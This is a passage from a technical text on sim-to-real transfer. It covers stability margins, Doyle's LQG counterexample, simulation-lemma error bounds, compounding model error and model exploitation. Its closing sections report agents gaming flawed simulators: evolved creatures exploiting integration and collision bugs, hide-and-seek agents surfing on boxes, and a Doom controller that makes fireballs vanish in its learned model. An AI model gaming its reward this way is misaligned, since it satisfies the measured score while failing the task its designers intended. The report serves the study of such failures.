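The ν-gap can also be used to guarantee stability. A controller that stabilises one model has a margin $m$, also between 0 and 1, and it will stabilise every other model whose ν-gap from the first is smaller than $m$. For unit feedback around $P_1$, $m$ is about 0.71, so the guarantee covers $P_3$, at a distance of 0.02, but not $P_2$, at 0.89. A model outside the guaranteed range may still be stable, as $P_2$ is with the gentler controller. To use the guarantee on a real machine, engineers need to measure its ν-gap from the model or make an assumption about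 it.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

The loop around $P_2$ failed with a crude controller, but an optimal design might be safer. A standard problem for testing this is *linear-quadratic* control, in which the state changes linearly with the command and the optimal controller minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. If the controller measures the whole state exactly, the optimal design has good margins: the gain can halve or grow without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60°.

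A controller with noisy measurements of only part of the state has to estimate the rest, and for Gaussian noise the optimal solution is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this design has no guaranteed stability margins.

The counterexample has two state variables, of which the controller measures only $x_1$, with noise $v$:

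$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance and $m$ is the strength of the command $u$. The design assumes $m=1$. Let $q$ be the weight on state errors in the cost and $\sigma$ the intensity of the disturbance. The loop becomes unstable if

$$m\ \ge\ 1+\frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

Both brackets are at least 4, so an increase of more than one sixteenth, or 6.25%, destabilises the loop whatever the values of $q$ and $\sigma$. If $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1,000, an increase of 0.09% is enough, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero as they grow.

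The controller estimates $x_2$ by running a copy of the model alongside the real system. If the command is slightly stronger in the real system than in the copy, the estimate is wrong, and a controller with high gains acts forcefully on it. In a simulator with $m=1$, this problem would never appear, and the controller would be the best possible one.

Doyle's system is unusual because the same disturbance pushes both state variables, so the result doesn't show that most LQG designs are fragile. If the disturbance entered only where the command does, designing for a very strong disturbance would bring the margins close to those of a controller that measures every state variable. But the result does show that optimality for one model guarantees nothing about other models, even very similar ones, so engineers have to check the margins of each design.

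### Policy search finds the same weakness

LQG control is a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations, in which the reward is the negative of the cost. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this to test whether a learning method that doesn't use the system's equations would avoid the problem. They used Doyle's system with time steps of 0.1 seconds and settings for which the optimal controller fails if the gain rises by 0.07%.

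Their linear policy had four adjustable parameters. The search started from 30,000 random settings of these parameters and took 100 steps toward higher reward from each. The best policy had a cost about 8% above the optimum. Its feedback loop became unstable if the gain rose by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%, and its phase margin was a third of a degree.

Venkataraman and Seiler used a very simple form of reinforcement learning. To save computing time, they calculated the rewards and their gradients exactly from the equations instead of estimating them from simulated runs. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a search optimizes its reward well, but it provides little evidence about what a large neural network would learn from noisy data. The weakness comes from the objective, because a reward calculated with one fixed gain includes no penalty for failing at another gain.

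Their second system was a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion and a fast, lightly damped vibration. They ran the search 25 times and found policies with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. For these policies they report the *disk margin*, which allows gain and phase to vary together. The guaranteed tolerance for an increase in gain ranged from 1.3% to 31%, so policies with similar costs can have very different margins.

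As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler propose varying the strength of the command during training. The training environment multiplies each command by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a random number between $-b$ and $b$. They repeated the search on Doyle's system 20 times for each of several values of $b$ up to 40%. As $b$ increased, the margin grew but performance worsened, so a designer can choose how much performance to give up for a larger margin.

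In this system, adding random disturbances to the training reduced the margins, and stronger disturbances reduced them further. A disturbance pushes the system from outside, whereas an error in the gain changes how the system responds to the controller, so training with disturbances does not necessarily prepare a policy for gain errors.

### Margins for neural policies

Some later methods build a margin into a neural controller. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) check the controller after each reinforcement learning step that improves its reward. If it no longer has a provable disk margin of the required size, they replace it with a nearby controller that does. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a flexible rod attached to a cart.

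The reason for using the disk margin is that separate gain and phase margins can mislead. A loop may tolerate a large change in gain or phase alone, yet become unstable when both change slightly at once. This matters in practice because American aviation regulations state some requirements in terms of gain and phase margins.

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the form of the policy instead. The method starts with a conventional controller that already stabilises the system, together with an observer, a program that predicts each measurement. A neural network then adds corrections based on the difference between prediction and measurement. Under certain conditions, the loop stays stable for any network that is itself stable, whatever reward the training uses. Barbara and colleagues write that proving stability for an ordinary neural policy is usually difficult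 or impossible. Both methods need a model of the system, so their guarantees hold for a real machine only if the model is close enough to it.

Direct measurements of gain and phase margins in ordinary deep reinforcement learning policies are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence is from Young and Pugeault (2026), who report in *GIFT* that high-scoring deep policies often make simulated systems with contact forces behave chaotically, so that a trivial change in the starting state leads to very different motion later. This sensitivity differs from a small gain margin, but it is a reason to worry about model error, which shifts the state slightly at every step. Further training with a reward for stability reduced the sensitivity while task performance remained comparable, so high scores did not require chaotic behavior.

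*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for a much simpler case. It tracks the stability margin of small neural controllers during training on a linear-quadratic problem with a single state variable. The margin stayed above zero throughout, and when it started small, it quickly increased. But these controllers see the whole state, so the result doesn't cover the partial measurements that cause the trouble in Doyle's system.

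*Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* describes how to measure a margin by experiment, without the equations. The tester resets the system near its resting point, feeds the controller observations that are $d$ steps old, and checks whether the motion settles. Repeating this with different values of $d$ locates the delay margin, and scaling the commands locates the gain margin in the same way. A team that can run 10,000 simulations can easily run this test in the simulator. The result is still simulated, but it shows how much extra gain or delay the policy could tolerate there.

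### Two controllers for one real pendulum

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested neural controllers on hardware by having them balance a pendulum upright on a motorised cart. They trained one controller on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and another on a simplified linear model. The linear model leaves out friction at the cart and hinge, along with some of the rotational energy, and treats the pendulum as always close to upright.

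Both controllers were neural networks of the same design, with hidden layers of 36 and 10 neurons. Each took the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pendulum as inputs, and produced a motor voltage between −10 and 10 volts. During training, each controller received a reward of 1 for every hundredth of a second in which the cart was within 0.2 m of the centre and the pendulum was within 0.2 radians (about 11°) of upright. Training ended when the controller could reliably balance the pendulum for about 20 seconds.

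Both controllers succeeded in simulation. The one trained on the linear model even balanced the pendulum in the detailed model, where the only sign of trouble was that the cart moved slightly past its 0.2 m limit.

Xu and Tran then ran each controller five times on the real pendulum. The controller from the linear model failed in three runs. In one, the pendulum fell within five seconds. In another, the cart left the track after about four seconds, and in the third it drifted off after almost 30 seconds of balancing. In the other two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook back and forth the whole time. Nobody touched the equipment during these five runs. The controller from the detailed model kept the pendulum upright and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14°, although it recovered more slowly from taps in one direction than in the other.

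They also compared the loops in simulation from 80,979 starting states. A run counted as stable if the cart stayed within its limit for 40 seconds and the pendulum ended within 0.05 radians of upright.

| Controller trained on | Tested in | Stable starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

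These percentages are useful for comparison but are not success rates for any realistic use, because Xu and Tran first sampled a wide region, with cart speeds of up to 10 m/s, and then concentrated on the area around starting states that had already worked. The fall from 33% to 20% comes from changing the model while keeping the same controller. The controller from the linear model also did worse in its own simulator than the other controller did in the detailed simulator, so it may have done badly partly because it was less robust.

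The neglected friction shows how feedback can make a small omission important. When Xu and Tran examined the pendulum without a controller, the parameters they had left out had relatively little influence on its motion, so the simplification looked reasonable. They then ranked 12 parameters by their influence on the motion in closed loop, and friction at the cart came fifth with the controller from the linear model but ninth with the controller from the detailed one. They conclude that leaving it out may be one of the main reasons for the failures. Their published values support this, since they imply that this friction provides about two fifths of the damping on the cart and the motor's electrical braking provides the rest.

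The evidence for this explanation is still weak. Xu and Tran did not test it directly by putting the friction back into the linear model and retraining. They had only one controller per model, and training is random, so a second controller trained on the linear model might have balanced the real pendulum. Each controller also had only five runs. If both were equally likely to fail, all three failures would still come from the linear model's controller about one time in twelve. That controller also balanced the pendulum in the detailed model, at least from the starting state they show, so the detailed model did not clearly predict the failures either. Sensor noise and delays could account for some of the difference.

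### When feedback shrinks the error

In many systems, feedback greatly reduces the effect of model error. If the real gain of $P_1$ is 50 instead of 100, its open-loop output halves. Under unit feedback with a target of 1, the output falls only from 0.990 to 0.980, because the controller increases the input in response to the larger shortfall.

Åström and Murray give the example of a cruise controller designed for a car of 1,600 kg travelling at 25 m/s in fourth gear. They simulated it on a hill with masses of up to 2,000 kg, three gears and speeds from 10 to 40 m/s. The largest speed error was between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s in every case, and the car returned to its set speed in about 15 seconds.

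The shower with the short pipe shows how the remaining loss depends on the size of the error. Suppose the controller uses a gain of 1, which is perfect if the tap works as expected, but each turn really has $1+e$ times the expected effect. Random disturbances with variance $\sigma_w^2$ also change the temperature every second. The error then follows $x_{t+1}=-e\,x_t+w_t$, and its long-run average square is

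$$\mathbb{E}[x^2]=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{1-e^2}$$

The average squared error rises by only 1% if $e$ is 10%, but by 33% if $e$ is 50%. It grows without limit as $e$ approaches 100%, because the loop nears the edge of stability.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the same pattern holds in linear-quadratic control generally. They studied the simplest approach, which is to fit a model to data and design the optimal controller as if the model were exact. If no part of the fitted model is off by more than $e$, and $e$ is small enough, then

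$$\text{extra cost}\le C\,e^2$$

where $C$ depends on the system. Halving the model error cuts this limit to a quarter. The square appears because the cost is flat near the optimal controller, like the bottom of a bowl. An error of size $e$ moves the controller away from the optimum by an amount proportional to $e$, and the cost rises with the square of that distance.

The theorem also covers controllers with noisy partial measurements, the setting of Doyle's counterexample. Mania and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because no single pair of values for the constant $C$ and the largest permitted error works for all systems. In a loop that is barely stable, $C$ is very large and the permitted error is very small. They also compare their approach with a robust design that allows for a set of possible models. The robust design's performance loss grows in proportion to $e$,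 which is worse for small errors, but the design keeps working at larger ones.

Whether feedback shrinks or magnifies a model error therefore depends on how the error compares with the loop's margin. For a stable linear loop, Åström and Murray give a condition that is sufficient for it to remain stable. Let $\Delta(\omega)$ be the relative error of the model at frequency $\omega$, and let $T(\omega)$ be the closed loop's response to a target that oscillates at that frequency. If the error itself introduces no instability, it is enough that at every frequency

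$$|\Delta(\omega)|<\frac{1}{|T(\omega)|}$$

For the cruise controller, the right-hand side is never below 0.87, so the model could be wrong by up to 87% at any frequency without making the loop unstable. At frequencies well above those the controller responds to, the model could be wrong by several hundred per cent. For unit feedback around $P_1$, the two missing lags produce an error of 112% at 6.5 cycles per second, which exceeds the limit of 109% at that frequency.

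High gain helps with slow errors, such as a heavier load or a weaker motor, because the controller corrects them more fully. But it also makes $T$ large at higher frequencies, where short delays and vibrations matter, and simulators often omit these effects. A policy that earns more reward by reacting faster can therefore have less margin for model error. Partial measurements add to the risk because the controller then depends on a model to estimate what isn't measured.

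For a neural policy, the calculation is valid only near one operating point, because the network's gain changes from state to state. A walking robot might tolerate a 30-millisecond delay while standing but fall with the same delay while turning, so engineers have to measure the margin in each kind of situation where the policy will be used. A loop that is stable in all of them can still accumulate error over a long run.

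## How small errors add up over many steps

A simulated step is almost impossible to tell from a real one when the simulator's per-step error $\delta$ is 0.001. But a run may last thousands of steps, and each step starts where the last one ended, so early errors carry over into later steps. The *simulation lemma* bounds the resulting gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality.

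Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, builds a model of it and plans with that model. They needed to know how accurate the model had to be for its predicted rewards to be reliable. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately and leaves the constants unspecified. Later work restated it using the distance between whole distributions, which gives an explicit formula.

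### Deriving the lemma

Suppose we evaluate a fixed policy in a simulator that has the right rewards and starting states but slightly wrong transitions, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be the policy's real and simulated values from state $s$, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them over all states. Both values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total for a reward of 1 at every step.

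Write $P(s'\mid s)$ and $\hat P(s'\mid s)$ for the real and simulated probabilities of the next state when the policy chooses the action. The first reward is the same in both, so the whole difference comes from what happens afterwards:

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)\big)V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)$$

The first sum averages the same values with two sets of probabilities. These differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, so the sum is at most $\delta$ times the range of $V$, or $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is an average of value differences, none of which exceeds $D$. Therefore

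$$D\le\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The error bound grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The simulator can go wrong at roughly that many steps, and each error can affect up to that many steps of later reward. Doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the bound. The maximum value also doubles, so the bound only doubles as a share of that value.

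The proof assumes that the policy takes the state as its input. If the policy uses noisy observations or memory, the state has to include them, and $\delta$ then includes errors in the observation model.

### Overlap and the tight bound

For long horizons, the formula allows errors larger than any that could occur. With $\delta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9999$, it allows an error about ten times the largest value any policy could have. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proof adds another $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, even when the total exceeds 1. The proof overcounts because it can count a run again after that run has already gone wrong.

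They avoid the double counting by tracking the *overlap* of two distributions, the probability they have in common:

$$\sum_s\min\big(p(s),q(s)\big)=1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of the real and simulated state after $t$ steps, and let $m_t$ be their overlap. Both start from the same distribution, so $m_0=1$. From any one state, the real and simulated distributions of the next state overlap by at least $1-\delta$. Hence

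$$m_{t+1}\ \ge\ \sum_s\min\big(p_t(s),q_t(s)\big)\sum_{s'}\min\big(P(s'\mid s),\hat P(s'\mid s)\big)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,m_t$$

and after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. Only the part outside the overlap can change the expected reward at step $t$, so that reward differs by at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. Adding up the discounted differences gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

$$|V-\hat V|\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-\delta)^t\right]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

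The two bounds are easier to compare as shares of the maximum value. With $x=\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the old bound is $x$ and the tight one is $x/(1+x)$. For $\delta=0.001$ they come to:

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Old bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 1,000% | 91% |

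The old bound is close to the tight one when $\delta$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$, but the two diverge as the horizon approaches $1/\delta$ steps. The tight bound never gives an impossibly large error, but an error of half the maximum value is still far too large for most uses.

### Failure rates over a whole run

Discounting can make the permitted error look small because it gives later steps little weight. The table gives only 1.9% for the satellite controller of Djebko and colleagues, which has a $\gamma$ of 0.95, but some of the controller's turns in orbit took more than 90 steps to settle. A reward after 90 steps has a weight of about 1%. The effective horizon is also only a rough cut-off. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 steps, but by a formula of Kearns and Singh, capturing all but 1% of the maximum value takes about 460.

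A failure rate has no discount. The overlap argument works for complete runs as well as single states, so the probability of any event within $T$ steps, including a failure, differs between simulator and reality by at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^T$$

With a per-step error of $\delta=0.001$, the guaranteed overlap after 1,000 steps is only 37%. If the robot with 10,000 clean runs needs 1,000 steps per run, the bound allows a real failure rate up to 63 percentage points above the simulated one. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1% with this bound would require a $\delta$ of about 1 in 100,000, which is the error tolerance of the claim about the robot.

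*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler limit, $\min\{1,T\delta\}$. For 100 steps it is 10%, close to the 9.5% that the overlap gives. At 1,000 steps it reaches 100%, so it no longer rules out any value.

### A two-state example that reaches the limit

Lobel and Parr show that nobody can improve their bound without further assumptions, because a very simple pair of environments attains it. The real environment has two states. The first pays a reward of 1 per step and the second pays nothing, and the system stays for ever in whichever state it starts in. The simulator is identical except that the first state leads to the second with probability $\delta$ per step. Starting from the first state,

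$$V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad\hat V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

and the difference is exactly the bound. The leak acts like extra discounting. With $\gamma=0.999$ and $\delta=0.001$, it cuts the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 500.

The reverse case, where the leak exists only in reality, is the worrying one for safety. Suppose the first state is a robot standing up and the second is a robot that has fallen and can't get up. The simulated robot never falls, however many times the simulation is run, but the real one falls in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

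The example assumes that the fall is permanent. If the robot gets up with probability 0.1 per step, it spends only about 1% of its time on the ground in the long run, and the error in its value drops from 50% of the maximum to about 1%. Model error therefore affects the value much less than the bound suggests when the system can recover from mistakes. But the probability of at least one fall is still 63%, which matters if a single fall breaks the robot.

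### Deviations in continuous states

For a robot's position or speed, total variation often gives no useful limit, because a simulator without randomness that is off by only 1 mm has a $\delta$ of 1, the maximum. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the Wasserstein metric. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so for this simulator it is 1 mm.

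The argument is simplest without randomness. Let $f(s,a)$ be the real next state and $\hat f(s,a)$ the simulated one, and suppose they are never more than $e$ apart when they start from the same state and action. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one real step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. Mathematicians call this the *Lipschitz constant* of $f$. If the simulated state $\hat s_t$ is already a distance $d_t$ from the real state $s_t$, then

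$$d_{t+1}\le\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(\hat s_t,a_t)\|+\|f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|\le e+L\,d_t$$

Each step stretches the old deviation by up to $L$ and adds up to $e$. Starting from no deviation, after $T$ steps

$$d_T\le e\left(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1}\right)=e\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

or simply $eT$ if $L=1$. For $e=0.001$ and 100 steps, the limit is under 0.01 if $L=0.9$, exactly 0.1 if $L=1$, and about 138 if $L=1.1$. So the same tiny error per step can be negligible or can make the prediction worthless, depending on whether the system damps deviations or stretches them.

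When $L$ is above 1, a more accurate simulator helps little. With $L=1.1$ and $e=0.001$, the limit on the deviation passes 0.1 after about 25 steps. Making the simulator ten times as accurate extends this only to about 48 steps. When $L$ is 0.9, the same improvement cuts the eventual limit on the deviation tenfold.

Asadi and colleagues prove the formula for random transitions too, and show that the error in a simple linear system equals it. In that example, the real system multiplies its state by $L$ at each step, and the simulator does the same but then adds $e$. They also show that the formula holds with the smaller of the real system's $L$ and the simulator's, which helps because engineers can study the simulator's $L$ directly.

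Discounting can limit the resulting error in value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the bound on the value error is finite only if $\gamma L$ is below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, $L$ must be below about 1.01. Above that threshold the bound is infinite, but if rewards are between 0 and 1, the value error still can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### What a policy does to the growth factor

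The formula for $d_T$ assumes a fixed sequence of actions. In closed loop, a deviation in the state also changes the next action. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, allow for this with a second constant, $L_\pi$, the most that the action can change per unit of change in the state. The growth factor then becomes

$$L(1+L_\pi)$$

where $L$ now also covers differences in the action. By this formula, a policy that reacts to the state can only make matters worse, which contradicts the way feedback works in a well-designed loop.

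The system $x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t$ with the policy $u_t=-0.5\,x_t$ becomes $x_{t+1}=0.6\,x_t$, so deviations shrink, and an error of 0.001 per step never adds up to more than 0.0025. With $L=1.1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, the formula gives a growth factor of 1.65 and an enormous error limit after 100 steps, because it adds the sizes of the two effects even though the policy pushes in the opposite direction. Engineers who know the closed loop can get a far better limit by calculating the loop's own growth factor. If the loop is unstable, though, the errors do grow.

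Timor and colleagues also measured how loose their bound on the value error is. They built 525 test cases, each with a deterministic system, a policy and a slightly altered copy of the system, so they knew the exact model error. The bound held in all of them. In the median case it was 29 times the true error for linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems and 286 times for a set of synthetic systems. But in the worst cases of both kinds the true error reached 99.9% of the bound, so dividing the bound by the median ratio is not a safe way to estimate the true error. They tested only cases where $\gamma L(1+L_\pi)$ was below 1, and say that what happens above this limit is an open question.

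### Growth in learned models

Experiments with learned simulators show that small errors can either level off or keep growing over many steps. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks to predict one step of a linear system with three state variables, then fed each prediction back in as the next input. They varied the system's eigenvalues, which determine whether deviations eventually die out or grow. With eigenvalues well below 1, the prediction error soon levelled off. The error rose sharply as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected the error more than any choice about the network or its training.

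In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026), a learned model of a power grid overestimated counts relative to the reference simulator by 1.6% after one step, 2.4% after two, 3.2% after five and 3.3% after ten. The growth formula with $e=1.6\%$ and $L=0.5$ gives very close values of 1.6%, 2.4%, 3.1% and 3.2%. The researchers could tolerate this bias because they used the model to rank candidate algorithms, and it shifted every score equally. It would matter more in a claim about an absolute failure rate.

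When a single error can spoil a whole run, the share of unspoiled runs tends to shrink as steps are added. *Imagine to Act* (2026) describes a model that generates the screen a computer user would see after each action, to produce training data for AI agents. A second model checked 1,599 simulated sequences for quality. After one step, 84.6% passed, but among sequences that reached ten steps, only 9.3% had passed at every step. If each step had an independent 84.6% chance of passing, about 19% would have passed all ten. The actual figure may be lower because later steps were harder, or because the longer sequences were harder from the start.

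Researchers have found ways to slow the growth of errors over many steps, but according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), none eliminates it. One common approach is to simulate only short runs, but this leaves failures that develop slowly untested.

### When errors cancel

The bounds assume that every error is as large as possible and pushes the result in the same direction. An exact formula for the gap shows what they discard:

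$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}g(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$$g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(T_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)-T_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)\big)V_{\text{sim}}(s')$$

Here $g$ is the simulator's error at one step, weighted by the value the simulator assigns to each next state. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts from the difference between the two values and takes absolute values only near the end. Until then, positive and negative values of $g$ in different states can cancel. An error also leaves the difference unchanged if it swaps two states of equal value. For example, a simulator may send a robot round the left side of a table when the real robot goes round the right, and still predict its score perfectly.

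Cancellation helps most when errors are random. With $L=1$ and an error of 0.001 per step, 100 errors in the same direction add up to 0.1, but if each has an independent random sign, the typical total is about 0.01. Many model errors are systematic, however. A wrong mass or a missing source of friction tends to push the prediction the same way at every step, as Euler's method does with the energy of a pendulum. Errors that cancel under one policy may add up under another.

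### An error limit for every state

All these formulas require someone to supply a value of $\delta$ or $e$. Kearns and Singh could obtain one because they studied environments with a finite number of states that the algorithm can visit repeatedly. Their algorithm treats a state as "known" only after it has tried every action there many times, and the number of tries needed grows with at least the fourth power of both the number of states and the number of steps. It replaces all other states with a single dead end that gives no reward, so the model doesn't predict reward from states the algorithm hasn't explored.

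A robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never visits the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't work. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), which proves the growth formula for learned models, requires the error limit to hold for all states and actions that the real and simulated runs visit. The simulated run may drift into states that the real system never reaches, where there are no measurements to compare with. Using the simulator's growth factor instead of the real one avoids this problem, because the error limit then has to hold only at states that the real run visits. But an error limit for future runs still has to cover states that no test has visited.

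The requirement is easier to meet if it limits the average error instead of the maximum. The old bound, $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, still holds if $\delta$ is the average total variation error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in reality, with later steps discounted. The tight bound no longer holds, because the average can be low even when the error at one step is disastrous, as with the catch in the drawer task. If the error in that task had been at most 0.001 at each of the 1,000 steps, instead of only on average, the success rate could have fallen by no more than 63 percentage points.

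## How training exploits a simulator's mistakes

The limits on accumulated error apply to a policy fixed in advance. Training, however, keeps the policies with the highest simulated scores, and some of those scores are high only because the simulator is wrong. The worst outcome is *model exploitation*, in which one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but performs worse in reality.

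### The best-looking of 1,000 policies

Suppose a team has 1,000 policies that would all score 70 on the real robot. Their simulated scores have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The team picks the policy with the highest simulated score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 3.24, so the chosen policy scores about 86 in the simulator, about 16 points too high, even though the simulator does not overrate policies on average.

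*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the estimates at face value. The expected overrating would be only about 4 points with three equally good policies and 24 with a million, so the effect grows slowly once the search is large.

Real policies differ in quality, which weakens the effect. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking policy leads the average by about 23 points in the simulator, and on average half of that lead is error. The search still helped, because the chosen policy is 11 or 12 points better than average, but the truly best of the 1,000 would be about 16 points better. Smith and Winkler likewise found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out. In 2007 they corrected their figures for this because their simulation model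 had contained an error, but the pattern held.

A team that knew both standard deviations could correct for the effect, in this case by halving the lead, but the standard deviation of the simulator's errors is usually unknown.

The errors of similar policies are also rarely independent. If the correlation between any two policies' errors is 0.75, the selection effect falls to about 8 points. An error shared by all the policies doesn't affect which one is chosen, but it still makes every score wrong.

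Training does more than choose from a finished list of policies. The algorithm changes a policy step by step to raise its simulated value, which is the real value plus an error, $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)+e(\pi)$. A change that increases the error raises the simulated value as much as one that improves the real value by the same amount. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, notes that training methods that follow the model's gradients can be very efficient but are more vulnerable to the model's errors.

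### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a version of this effect for robots. They treat the simulator's settings $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients, as random, and train on $n$ sampled settings. If $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the value of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under settings $\xi$, training maximises the average

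$$\hat J_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

The *simulation optimisation bias* is the expected score of the policy that looks best on the sample, minus the best score achievable over all settings:

$$b=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\ \ge 0$$

On any sample, the best-looking policy scores at least as well as any other policy $\theta'$. Averaged over samples, its score is therefore at least the true value of $\theta'$. This also holds when $\theta'$ is the truly best policy, so the best-looking policy's average score can't be lower than the best policy's true value.

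Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected score of the best-looking policy never rises as $n$ increases, so a larger sample cannot increase the bias. They use a related estimate to decide when to stop training. But the bias measures only how well the $n$ settings represent the full range. If every version of the simulated drawer lacks a catch, the bias can be close to zero for a policy that fails on every real drawer.

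### Evolved robots and physics-engine bugs

Researchers met this problem in the 1990s with artificial evolution, which repeatedly copies the highest-scoring controllers with random changes. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) used measurements of a real Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, to build a simulation of it. They evolved controllers in the simulation that avoided obstacles or moved towards light. The behaviour carried over to the real robot best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Muratore and colleagues explain that early robotics researchers added noise so that controllers could not depend on small details of the simulation.

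*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes several other simulators with flaws that no amount of sensor noise would hide. When Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, his physics engine used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary motion. But some creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water. The false energy that Euler's method adds per step grows with the square of the frequency, by the formula for the pendulum, so a motion ten times as fast gains a hundred times as much. Other creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

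A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. In one long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out. The creatures used the energy from these pushes to vibrate across the floor.

Reinforcement learning produces the same kind of result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, so the seekers could not use it. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of a box, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground.

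### An agent that cheated its learned model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, measured how large the gap can become. In their task, taken from the video game *Doom*, monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network on recordings of random play to predict the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside that network's predictions.

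In early experiments, the controller sometimes moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed this partly to the controller receiving the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's variables.

They could make the learned game more random by raising a setting called the temperature, and trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

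| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that acts at random scores 210 in the real game, so the controller with a nearly perfect simulated score was no better than random. Adding randomness to the simulation made the model's mistakes harder to exploit, but too much made the task harder to learn.

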